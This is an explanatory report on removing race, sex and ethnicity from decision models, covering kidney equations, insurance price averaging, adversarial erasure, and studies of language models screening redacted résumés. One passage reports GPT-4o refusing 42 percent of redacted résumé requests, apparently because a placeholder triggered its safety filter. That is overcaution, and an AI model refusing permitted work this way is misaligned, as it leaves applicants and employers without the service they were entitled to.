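The argument depends on a cut-off at which the benefits and burdens of treatment balance, and the eGFR of 20 at which waiting time begins is not such a cut-off. A patient just above it can lose years of waiting time, and hardly anyone would be indifferent to that. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues also say that including race may be more valuable when doctors have to ration care, because treatment then depends on how patients rank against each other. A small average benefit across the population can still matter a good deal to a group whose members are often near the cut-off.

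### Guidance and US rules in late 2026

Medical guidance has moved towards leaving race out, one formula at a time. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the race-free 2021 kidney equation (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*). The American Thoracic Society recommends race-neutral lung equations for all patients (*Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race*). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools. In the Philadelphia area, twelve health systems agreed to drop race from four tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients there moved onto or up the kidney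 transplant list after the systems adopted the race-free equation.

Federal rules neither require hospitals to use race in these tools nor ban it outright. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

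The duty to look for risky tools applies only to tools that take a protected attribute as an input. It would not cover a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted cost without using race, although the general ban on discrimination would. After a court struck down the gender identity provisions in the regulations that include this duty, HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce their protections against race discrimination.

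A month later, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The department still acts against intentional discrimination and may treat unequal results as evidence of it. LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* notes that the change does not extend to other laws. But patients now have little recourse under Title VI if a race-blind model underserves them by accident.

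## Can a model be trained to ignore an attribute?

The simplest way to make a model ignore an attribute is to delete it and refit the model on the remaining inputs, as the developers of the 2021 kidney equation did with race. If some of those inputs are good proxies for the attribute, the model can use them in its place. Two more ambitious methods are meant to prevent this. The first is to train the model with the attribute included, then set it to the same value for everyone when making decisions. This removes proxy effects fairly reliably if the developer has records of the attribute, though it can leave groups with very unequal results. The second is to erase the attribute from the model's internal representation of the data. This is hard to do completely, and when base rates differ between groups, it can make decisions both less accurate and less fair.

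### Learning with the attribute, deciding without it

A blind prediction weights each group by P(s | x), its likelihood given a person's other inputs, which is how a postcode becomes a proxy. The alternative is to fit an aware model, *f(x, s)*, and then average its predictions with the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of the population:

averaged prediction = Σₛ P(s) · f(x, s)

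In the earlier loan example, this gives both postcodes 0.65 instead of the blind model's 0.53 and 0.77.

The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind for setting prices and deciding eligibility. They argue that it removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model that excludes every input correlated with race or sex. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, say this method is essentially the same as theirs, and they add a mathematical justification for it.

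They illustrate the problem with an invented health insurer whose female customers smoke more and claim more than its male customers. The first three columns of the table follow from their figures, and the last applies the averaging formula, with women making up 45 percent of customers. All numbers are claims per 100 customers.

| | Women | Men | Blind price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
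| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

Smoking adds 2.7 claims per 100 among women and 0.7 among men, but under the blind price smokers pay for 5.3 more claims per 100 than nonsmokers. This is because 85 percent of the smokers are women, so the price for smokers includes most of the extra cost of insuring women. Under the averaged price, smokers pay for 1.6 more claims per 100, which is between the true effects for the two sexes. Women still pay slightly more than men on average because more of them smoke.

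The averaging method therefore keeps inputs that help predict the outcome in their own right. Lindholm and colleagues contrast a customer's native language, which may reveal ethnicity but hardly affects health costs, with diabetes, which is more common in some ethnic groups and also expensive to treat. An insurer using the method could still charge for diabetes, but only for what diabetes itself costs, and language would have almost no effect on the price.

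Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, describe a simpler version called *train-then-mask*. The developer trains a model on all the inputs, including sex. When the model makes decisions, the developer enters the same sex for everyone, for example by treating every applicant as a man, and moves the cut-off to wherever it gives the most accurate results on records held back from training. They tried this with a linear model on a well-known US census dataset called Adult, in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year:

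| | Accuracy | Women selected | Men selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware model | 82.5% | 7.8% | 24.8% | 17.0 points |
| Blind model | 82.4% | 8.0% | 24.3% | 16.3 points |
| Train-then-mask | 82.3% | 9.6% | 18.8% | 9.2 points |

Deleting sex hardly changed the gap, while masking sex after training nearly halved it. Most of the reduction in the last column came from selecting fewer men rather than more women. On two other datasets, masking did only slightly better than deletion. The gap between age groups in German credit records fell from 23 points to 19, and the gap between Black and White defendants in the COMPAS records fell from 22 to 20.

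Entering one value for everyone works best when the attribute only adds to or subtracts from the score. If it also changes how another input affects the score, the result depends on which value is entered. The invented insurer would charge smokers for 2.7 extra claims per 100 if it treated everyone as a woman, but for only 0.7 if it treated everyone as a man. Averaging avoids having to choose one value arbitrarily.

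Neither version is designed to equalize decision rates, and sometimes that is an advantage. Ghili and colleagues imagine a university that admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B. It still discriminates against group A, because between two applicants with the same test score and extracurricular record, it admits only the one from group B. Group A has the higher admission rate because its members have much higher test scores. A developer who equalized the admission rates would take places away from group A, which already faces discrimination. A model trained with the attribute can instead detect the penalty against group A and remove it.

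However, averaged or masked predictions fail other tests of fairness. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that no method for removing proxy effects, including theirs, keeps scores calibrated. In the invented insurer's case, women cost more to insure than the averaged price they are charged and men cost less, a mismatch that a ban on pricing by sex requires.

### Insurance in the European Union

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Test-Achats case that insurers could no longer charge women and men different premiums, even if statistics showed that their risks differed. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Insurance pricing* that the rules cover indirect as well as direct pricing by sex. Deleting sex from the pricing model prevents only direct pricing. If smoking is more common among women, for example, the insurer could still base a smoker's premium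 partly on the likelihood that the smoker is a woman.

Some life insurers responded to the ruling with a crude form of averaging, mixing men's and women's tables of death rates into a single table, according to Lindholm and colleagues' review of earlier research. Other insurers had an incentive to look for proxies, and the review cites a suggestion by Guillén (2012) that companies could replace sex with inputs that closely track it. This evidence doesn't show how far women's and men's premiums converged after the ruling, or whether customers were better off.

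A real insurer's data provide some direct evidence of proxy effects, although the evidence concerns ethnicity. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports that, for a portfolio of motor insurance policies, standard pricing models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices. The researchers recommend averaging to remedy this.

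If an insurer adopts averaging, its premiums may no longer add up to the cost of the claims. In the smoking example, the insurer expects 112 claims, but the averaged prices bring in only enough for about 111. Blind prices do not have this problem. The shortfall arises because most of the customers who smoke are women, and averaging ignores this overlap between the two sources of risk. The insurer can correct it by raising every price by about 1 percent or by changing the weights. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that the weights need not equal the population shares and that an insurer may choose them to make the total correct. In this example, counting women as 48 percent of customers instead of 45 percent would remove the shortfall.

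Averaging is also only one of several possible repairs. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another and compares the two in a simulation where men are the riskier group. The proposed method's price rises faster with risky behaviour than the averaged price does, and the riskiest customers pay more than even a man would if pricing used sex.

The data requirements are harder to get round. The insurer needs records of the attribute it may not use, and it needs people from every group at each level of the other inputs. The invented insurer's figure for male smokers rests on four claims, and if no men smoked, the insurer could not tell from its records what a male smoker would cost. The better a proxy is, the more the averaged price depends on guesses about combinations with few or no people in them.

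Even a correct averaged price can drive away low-risk customers. If they have to pay for high-risk ones, some may buy less insurance or none, leaving the insurer with a more expensive group. Lindholm and colleagues mention this danger and do not argue that every insurer should adopt their formula. They also note that a finding of discrimination under European law requires a real disadvantage to a protected group as well as a proxy, so the adjustment may sometimes be legally unnecessary. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) consider a similar adjustment as one option for regulators, who would require companies to use models that isolate the predictive power of inputs unrelated to protected groups.

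### Can the method reward irrelevant traits?

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to methods that use an attribute in training but withhold it from decisions. Such a model has no record of who belongs to the disadvantaged group when it makes a decision, so it may help people whose other data most resembles that group's and harm members whose data doesn't.

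Lipton and colleagues give the example of an invented company that has always hired on experience alone. Its female applicants have five years' experience on average and its male applicants eleven, so it hires many more men. The women also have longer hair on average. The researchers trained a model to hire both sexes at about the same rate without seeing anyone's sex, and the model did it by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years' experience, whom the company would have hired before, and accepted several long-haired men with less experience.

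The researchers found a milder version of this in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections to simulate past bias. The remaining inputs predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The researchers then trained a model on half of these records to bring the admission rates closer together. When they tested it on the other half, 43 applicants lost their places, including five women.

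Lipton and colleagues would tell the decision-maker each applicant's sex and use separate cut-offs for men and women. They prove that this gives the most accurate decisions for any chosen gap in selection rates. It also preserves the ranking of applicants within each group, so the company would hire the most experienced women, regardless of their hair. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs could make the rates almost equal while reducing accuracy by less than a further 1 percent. The method without access to applicants' sex could not raise women's admission rate above 78 percent of men's.

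These are strong arguments against asking a blind model for equal decision rates, but much weaker ones against averaging. In the example, past hiring depended only on experience. Given enough records, a model trained on experience, hair length and sex would learn to ignore hair length and sex, and averaging would not change that. The women would also get no help, because they do have less experience.

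Ghili and colleagues offer a second reply. They treat changes of order within a group as the main symptom of proxy use, and count the pairs of people whose order differs from an aware model's ranking. In the Adult data, deleting sex from a linear model reversed 1.6 percent of the pairs, while masking it after training reversed none. They prove that masking preserves the order in any model that ranks the members of each group by the same formula, which includes ordinary linear and logistic models. Neural networks need not rank people this way, and masking reversed 5.8 percent of the pairs in them, compared with 8.3 percent for deletion. A method that relabelled the training data to equalise selection rates reversed 14.6 percent, much as Lipton and colleagues would expect.

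The remedy proposed in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) also conflicts with US employment law. The paper cites a 1991 amendment that forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. Averaging or masking may then be the best option an employer has left.

### Training a network against an adversary

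The second approach tries to remove the attribute from the representation, so that no later step of the computation can use it. Researchers have developed it mostly for neural networks that read images or tables, though similar edits are possible inside a language model that screens résumés. The standard technique is *adversarial training*, in which a developer divides the network into three parts. An *encoder* turns each record into a representation, a *predictor* uses the representation to predict the outcome, and an *adversary* uses it to guess the sensitive attribute. Training repeats the following steps many times:

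1. The predictor and the adversary each make a guess from the same representation.
2. The training program compares both guesses with the records and adjusts each part to do better next time.
3. It then adjusts the encoder to help the predictor and hinder the adversary. To do this, it works out the change to the encoder that would help the adversary most and makes the opposite change, a step known as *gradient reversal*.

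The developer chooses how much weight the third step gives to hindering the adversary, and can discard the adversary when training ends.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to a model that can make predictions from a new table without further training. Users mark a column as sensitive, and the model is designed to leave it out of its representation of each person. On income data from Alabama, a second model could recover gender, race or age from an ordinary version's representations with an average AUC of 0.746. With the strongest adversarial setting, this fell to 0.542, close to guessing. Across 120 census tasks, several measures of unfairness fell by 32 to 75 percent compared with the strongest model of the same type, while accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percent. Erasure can work, but many lenders or hospitals would not accept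 the larger losses in accuracy.

### Why complete erasure costs accuracy

Some loss is unavoidable if the groups have different base rates. Suppose 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have a disease, and a developer has completely erased group membership from the model's representation. The representation then has the same distribution in both groups, a condition called *full invariance*. Anything the model computes from it also has the same distribution in both groups, so the model flags the same share, *q*, of each group as ill.

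If *q* is 20 percent, the model flags too few people in group A and too many in group B. It must miss ill people amounting to at least 10 percent of group A and wrongly flag healthy people amounting to at least 10 percent of group B. More generally, a group's error rate can't be smaller than the distance between *q* and the group's base rate, so

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |q − 0.3| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.2

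Changing *q* moves errors from one group to the other, but the sum of their error rates can't fall below the difference between their base rates. For example, flagging 30 percent of everyone could give perfect results in group A and a 20 percent error rate in group B. A real model may already make more errors than this minimum, so a developer can't tell from the formula alone how much erasure will reduce accuracy.

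Complete erasure also satisfies demographic parity but violates equalized odds. With *q* at 20 percent, the most accurate model possible would find every ill person in group B but only two thirds of those in group A.

Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on five tables of records about people and on two diagnoses from chest X-rays. They compared full invariance with a weaker condition, *class-wise invariance*, which requires the representation to look the same across groups only among people with the same outcome. Ill people in group A must resemble ill people in group B, and likewise for healthy people, but the model may still learn that more of group A is ill. Exact class-wise invariance guarantees equalized odds. They approximated each kind of invariance with a *normalizing flow*, a method that reshapes the groups' data until the distributions nearly match.

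The table shows Parikh and colleagues' main results for the Adult data. AUROC is another name for AUC. They first removed half the high-earning women from the data, which left base rates of 6 percent for women and 31 percent for men, compared with 11 and 30 percent in the original data.

| | AUROC for income | AUC for recovering sex | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
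| Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Class-wise invariance | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Full invariance nearly equalised selection rates, but it made the ranking much worse and widened the gap in error rates. Class-wise invariance lost little accuracy and apparently closed most of the error gap. The error-gap result needs checking, because the paper's separate list of individual runs shows class-wise gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on the same data, no better than full invariance. Results from a Dutch census dataset support class-wise invariance more firmly. Full invariance raised the error gap on that dataset from 0.05 to 0.31, while the class-wise gap was 0.03 in the main results and 0.06 to 0.07 in the list of runs.

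Whether full invariance widens the gap on the Adult data also depends on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose cut-offs that balanced the two kinds of error, which for these models meant selecting people with a predicted chance of roughly 20 percent or more. At a cut-off of 50 percent, full invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, largely because the model then selected very few people of either sex. On the Dutch data, full invariance widened the gap at both cut-offs.

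The X-ray results were more favourable to erasure. Parikh and colleagues again removed half the women with each disease, and full invariance lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 and cut the equalized-odds gap roughly in half, from about 0.10 to 0.05. Class-wise invariance reduced the gap further, to between 0.01 and 0.02. Base rates differed by at most about 10 points here, compared with 25 in the Adult data, which may explain why full invariance did less damage. The erasure was also incomplete, since a second model could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. A moderate setting that removed less information produced smaller gaps in error rates than the strongest setting.

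Class-wise invariance has its own drawbacks. If women with a disease tend to have a more severe form of it than men, making ill women look like ill men removes the difference in severity, so later steps can't use it. The scores are also no longer calibrated within each group. Because the method sorts people by recorded outcome, it inherits any label bias. If doctors have failed to diagnose many ill women, training will treat those women as healthy and push them to resemble healthy men.

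Class-wise invariance holds up better than full invariance when groups' base rates diverge after training. Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates and tested them on groups with increasingly unequal ones. The fully invariant models' gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-wise models' equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.05 or below.

### Attributes that survive erasure

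A network can defeat its adversary during training and still encode the attribute, because it only has to defeat that particular adversary. A new model trained later may find a pattern that the adversary missed. When Parikh and colleagues used adversarial training on the chest X-rays, a new model recovered sex from the representations with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary network's representations. They tried eight strengths of adversary and repeated the training five times, and sex remained recoverable throughout.

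They also explored other methods on a smaller scale, training each of 51 configurations only once. Several left sex easy to recover. After one method removed everything a linear formula can detect, more flexible models could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.96. Another variant reduced linear recovery almost to chance, but flexible models still reached 0.83 to 0.91. Most methods that came close to erasing sex made the diagnosis less accurate, and the most thorough of them lowered the AUROC for the disease from 0.84 to about 0.75. Of the methods that succeeded, the one that reduced accuracy least left the representation unchanged and removed sex only from the final risk score. It left recoverability from the score at 0.51 and the AUROC for the disease at about 0.83, and it may be enough for a hospital that sees only the score.

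A developer therefore can't take a smaller fairness gap as proof that a network has forgotten an attribute. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from erasure because the erasure had failed, and the networks only relied on the attribute a little less. They consider reducing that reliance a reasonable goal in itself. In their experiments, ordinary training always encoded more about group membership than accurate prediction required.

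### Networks that pay more attention to the group

Developers who want equal decision rates often penalise the network for treating groups differently on average, without trying to erase the attribute. Lohaus and colleagues found that this penalty tends to make the network encode group membership more strongly.

The researchers used photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", "young", "attractive" and "male". For each of 72 pairs of labels, they trained networks to predict the first label, with a penalty for selecting people with and without the second label at different rates. They varied the size of the penalty, then froze each network and tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover the second label from its representation. In 71 of the 72 pairs, accuracy tended to rise with the penalty, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks were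 penalized for predicting "attractive" at different rates for men and women, the classifier's accuracy at recovering sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98 percent.

Lipton and colleagues' proof about separate cut-offs explains why. The most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to use a different cut-off for each group, which requires knowing each person's group. Training will therefore reward a network for inferring the group from a face if it can. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for models that predict an amount, such as a salary. If the attribute is unavailable, making the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity involves implicitly inferring it.

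Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did this explicitly. They combined its predictions of the task and the protected attribute so that people who appeared to belong to the disadvantaged group received a bonus. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. The researchers could also identify individuals whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted had their apparent race or gender been different. They conclude that penalised networks practise disparate treatment and would probably be unlawful in many situations in the United States.

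They do not expect the same of networks trained to erase the attribute from their representations, which is the opposite goal. But full invariance may also require unequal treatment. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in two groups, the model can make the groups' representations match only by handling similar patients differently depending on their group. A hospital may instead want two patients with the same symptoms to get the same diagnosis, which means that changing only a patient's group should leave the prediction unchanged. That condition allows the groups to have different rates of diagnosis. It is also hard to test in medicine, because no one can change a patient's sex on an X-ray while keeping everything else about the body the same.

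## Does redacting a résumé stop a language model from favouring a group?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can work out an applicant's ethnicity or gender from a résumé with the name deleted, using details such as languages, clubs and hobbies. It is much less clear how often this changes who gets an interview. The answer varies with the model, the clue and the test method.

### How a language model screens a résumé

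A language model can screen résumés without any training on past hiring decisions. The employer writes instructions in ordinary language and adds the job advertisement and the résumé. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used typical instructions, which told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview, allowing only "yes" or "no". An employer could also ask for a score from 1 to 100, or show the model two résumés and ask which is better. A model can look fair in one of these formats and biased in another.

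*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes the redaction software used by a Dutch platform for academic jobs. The software removes names, contact details, addresses, birth dates and national identity numbers. It finds some of these, such as email addresses, by their fixed pattern, and others with a model that recognises names. It keeps the names of universities because they help show how relevant a candidate is. Redacted résumés usually also keep the applicant's languages, activities and hobbies.

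### What models do with a name

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points among recruiters at large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

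Redacting names would therefore have helped Black applicants when GPT-3.5 screened them, but with most later models it would remove a small advantage. An employer that wants equal treatment has reason to redact them in both cases.

Models that favour women in one task may still favour men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised résumés and asked five older models to estimate a suitable salary for each. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by an average of 1 to 2.8 percent.

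The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, these explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the phrases explained the rest. Ordinary redaction would leave the phrases in. But the phrases may have an effect without revealing gender, because a model may expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, whatever the person's sex.

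### Taking the name out

The clearest success for redaction comes from Japan. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models to score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, under male and female names. The models gave women higher scores. In a comparison of named and redacted résumés, women had an advantage of 0.139 points with the name present, and removing the name cut that advantage by 0.135. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no reliable difference.

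This result is limited because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Once the software had removed it, the two versions were identical, so only random variation could make a model's answers differ. The experiment shows only that redaction works when the name is the sole clue to gender. On real résumés, men and women also differ in what they have done and how they describe it.

Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore had to leave the model out of their estimate. An employer whose software counted a missing answer as a "no" would have rejected these applicants because of a measure meant to protect them.

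The software can also miss names. Mohammadi and colleagues audited the Dutch tool with 300 invented CVs. It removed every email address but only 88 percent of phone numbers and, at first, 92 percent of surnames. When a name included a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", the tool missed the whole name. After the researchers fixed this fault, it removed 96.6 percent of surnames.

The missed names probably did little harm, because names barely affect this tool's scores. The tool only suggests the order in which the hiring committee reads CVs. A small language model turns each CV into a list of numbers, and a simple formula, trained on the committee's own judgments of a few CVs, uses those numbers to rank the rest. Replacing a name with one that suggested a different gender or ethnicity moved the score by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, while changing the phone number moved it by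 0.5. Swapping names moved at most one CV into or out of the top 75. Hiding the universities, which the tool keeps on purpose, moved scores by about 1 point. The universities were invented, so the names of famous ones could matter more.

### What the rest of the résumé gives away

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much a résumé reveals without a name. The study was set in Singapore, where about 74 percent of residents are Chinese, 14 percent Malay and 9 percent Indian. For each of 100 job advertisements, they generated one résumé without a name, then made 40 versions of it by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version was meant to suggest a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). A Malay man's version might list Malay, the martial art silat and crowd control at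 a mosque, while a Chinese woman's might list Mandarin, the Girl Guides and baking. Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

The researchers asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and measured the guesses by their *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. For Malay candidates, *precision* is the share of a model's "Malay" guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of Malay résumés that the model labels as Malay.

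F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels 100 résumés as Malay and is right about 80 of them, but the set contains 160 Malay résumés. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. A perfect F1 score is 1. Averaged over the groups, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues removed everything else from the extra section, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97, and when they removed the languages too, it fell to 0.13. The model needed several weaker clues to infer gender. It scored 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore could also infer both from the whole section, scoring 0.96 for gender and 1.00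 for ethnicity.

Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that the Singapore experiment can't show that deleting the list of languages is enough to hide ethnicity, because the languages were always removed last. Nobody had tested whether the other details would reveal ethnicity without them. Chen and Xiao therefore wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Most included community work, activities and interests that suggested one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese).

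Nine models identified the intended background in 75.7 percent of cases, so deleting the languages isn't enough. All nine were right every time when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the best model was right 69 percent of the time and the worst less than 9 percent. The average therefore depends on how many obvious clues the researchers put in, and we can't use it to estimate how often a model could identify real applicants' backgrounds.

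If an applicant has a chatbot write their résumé, their name can also affect the wording, and deleting the name afterwards doesn't undo that. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous profiles of German job seekers, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. It was right about 83 percent of the time for résumés by ChatGPT, 88 percent for Gemini and 67 percent for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

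The main clue to a person's gender was the neutral word *Fachkraft*, which means a specialist of either sex. All three models tended to use it for women, while ChatGPT preferred *Fachmann* (literally "specialist man") for men. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with its female equivalent, *Fachfrau*, but the choice between the merged form and *Fachkraft* still revealed the person's gender.

Ethnicity hardly leaked. For the same three models, the classifier could tell German from Turkish names only 50 to 52 percent of the time. This is consistent with the findings from Singapore and Sydney, because the researchers there had added ethnic clues to the résumés, while the German profiles contained none and the models evidently invented few. A classifier that does more than count words might find more clues. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the leaked information affects hiring,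 but as a precaution they suggest leaving one's name out when asking a chatbot to write a résumé.

### Does the model act on what it can infer?

Studies of X-rays have already shown that a model may recover an attribute without using it. Tan and colleagues tested whether the details on a résumé affect decisions by asking 18 models to compare each version with the original résumé, which lacked the extra section. A version earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so a model that ignored the section would give each version 50 percent of the points. The table shows the averages when the models did not have to give reasons.

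| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men (25 jobs) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly done by women (25 jobs) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed (50 jobs) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Résumés for every group did better than the original, so most of the advantage came from having an extra section. The gaps between the groups are smaller, at 4 to 7 points, but the groups rank in nearly the same order in all three rows.

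In a second test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job. The average group did so for only about 30 percent of jobs, when every group would have done so for every job if the extra section made no difference. The best and worst of the eight groups were about 6 percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce some gap, but the models agreed on the order of the groups far more than chance would explain. Chinese men did best overall, and Malay and Indian women tended to come near the bottom.

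Asking the models to give reasons before deciding did not reliably reduce favouritism. The average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scores, but the gap shrank for about as many models as it grew.

The reason for the gaps is less clear. Some details, such as leading a robotics club, could be relevant to the job, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models and résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The versions with Mandarin did best with all four models, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the job advertisements required a language, but Mandarin is useful in a city where most people are Chinese, and a model might favour it for that reason rather than as a sign of ethnicity. Malay and Indian applicants would lose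 out either way, but an employer could defend the gap more easily if the skill mattered for the job.

### When a test forces a choice

Comparing résumés in pairs can also make a model look much more biased than it is. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, the models tended to choose whichever résumé came first. The models also preferred résumés with extra text, even if the text suggested no ethnic group. They chose résumés with this neutral text 64.8 percent of the time, more often than résumés with text suggesting any of the five backgrounds (58.8 to 63.4 percent). In comparisons with Anglo versions, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold commonly used for disparate impact.

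The apparent discrimination disappeared when the researchers allowed ties. Seven of the nine models then rated the candidates as tied in at least 94 percent of comparisons. Forcing a choice can make a model appear to discriminate because a preference too slight to matter when ties are allowed then decides every case. Suppose a model would rate every pair of candidates as tied but, when forced to choose, picks the Anglo candidate 72 times out of 100. The ratio is then 28 to 72, or 0.39.

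This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Singapore study. Tan and colleagues call their comparison a forced choice, but they told the models to declare a tie if the candidates were equally suitable. A preference for extra text could explain why every group's version beat the original résumé, but not why Chinese versions beat it more often than Indian ones, particularly since a résumé's length had almost no relation to how often it won. The groups also ranked in a similar order when the models scored candidates separately instead of choosing between them.

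Chen and Xiao also asked for separate scores, and those for minority candidates differed from those for Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When they asked whether to shortlist each candidate, most of the models recommended everyone, so no gap could appear. This may be because every candidate met all the essential requirements of the job. In Singapore, the researchers had deliberately given candidates less experience than the job called for, which left more room for other details to affect the decision. Chen and Xiao warn that their measures are too coarse to rule out a small effect.

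Even a tiny difference in scores can matter if an employer interviews only the top scorers. An employer with 200 applicants and ten interviews can't declare everyone tied, so a forced choice may be the more realistic test for that employer. The employer could avoid the problem by drawing lots among candidates with nearly equal scores.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, offer better evidence that models act on a race they have inferred. They took anonymised information technology résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). They also gave the models a description of the employer, based on Meta's public careers pages, and told them not to discriminate. The models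 favoured the applicants with ties to Black colleges. The largest gap in interview rates, across this test and a related one that used names, was 7.6 percentage points.

Telling the models not to discriminate removed nearly all bias in tests with names and bare instructions. But when Karvonen and Marks added details about the company, or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta made little difference. An employer may therefore miss the bias if it tests a model with a simpler prompt than the one it will use.

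A college can signal other things besides race, such as prestige. The researchers' main evidence that race was responsible comes from an experiment in which they edited the models' internal representations:

1. They ran invented descriptions of candidates through a model, some suggesting a White person and some a Black person, and recorded the internal numbers at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. The result is a *direction* in which the internal numbers tend to shift when the candidate's race changes.
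3. While the model read a new résumé, they measured how far its internal numbers lay along that direction and moved them to the midpoint between the two groups.

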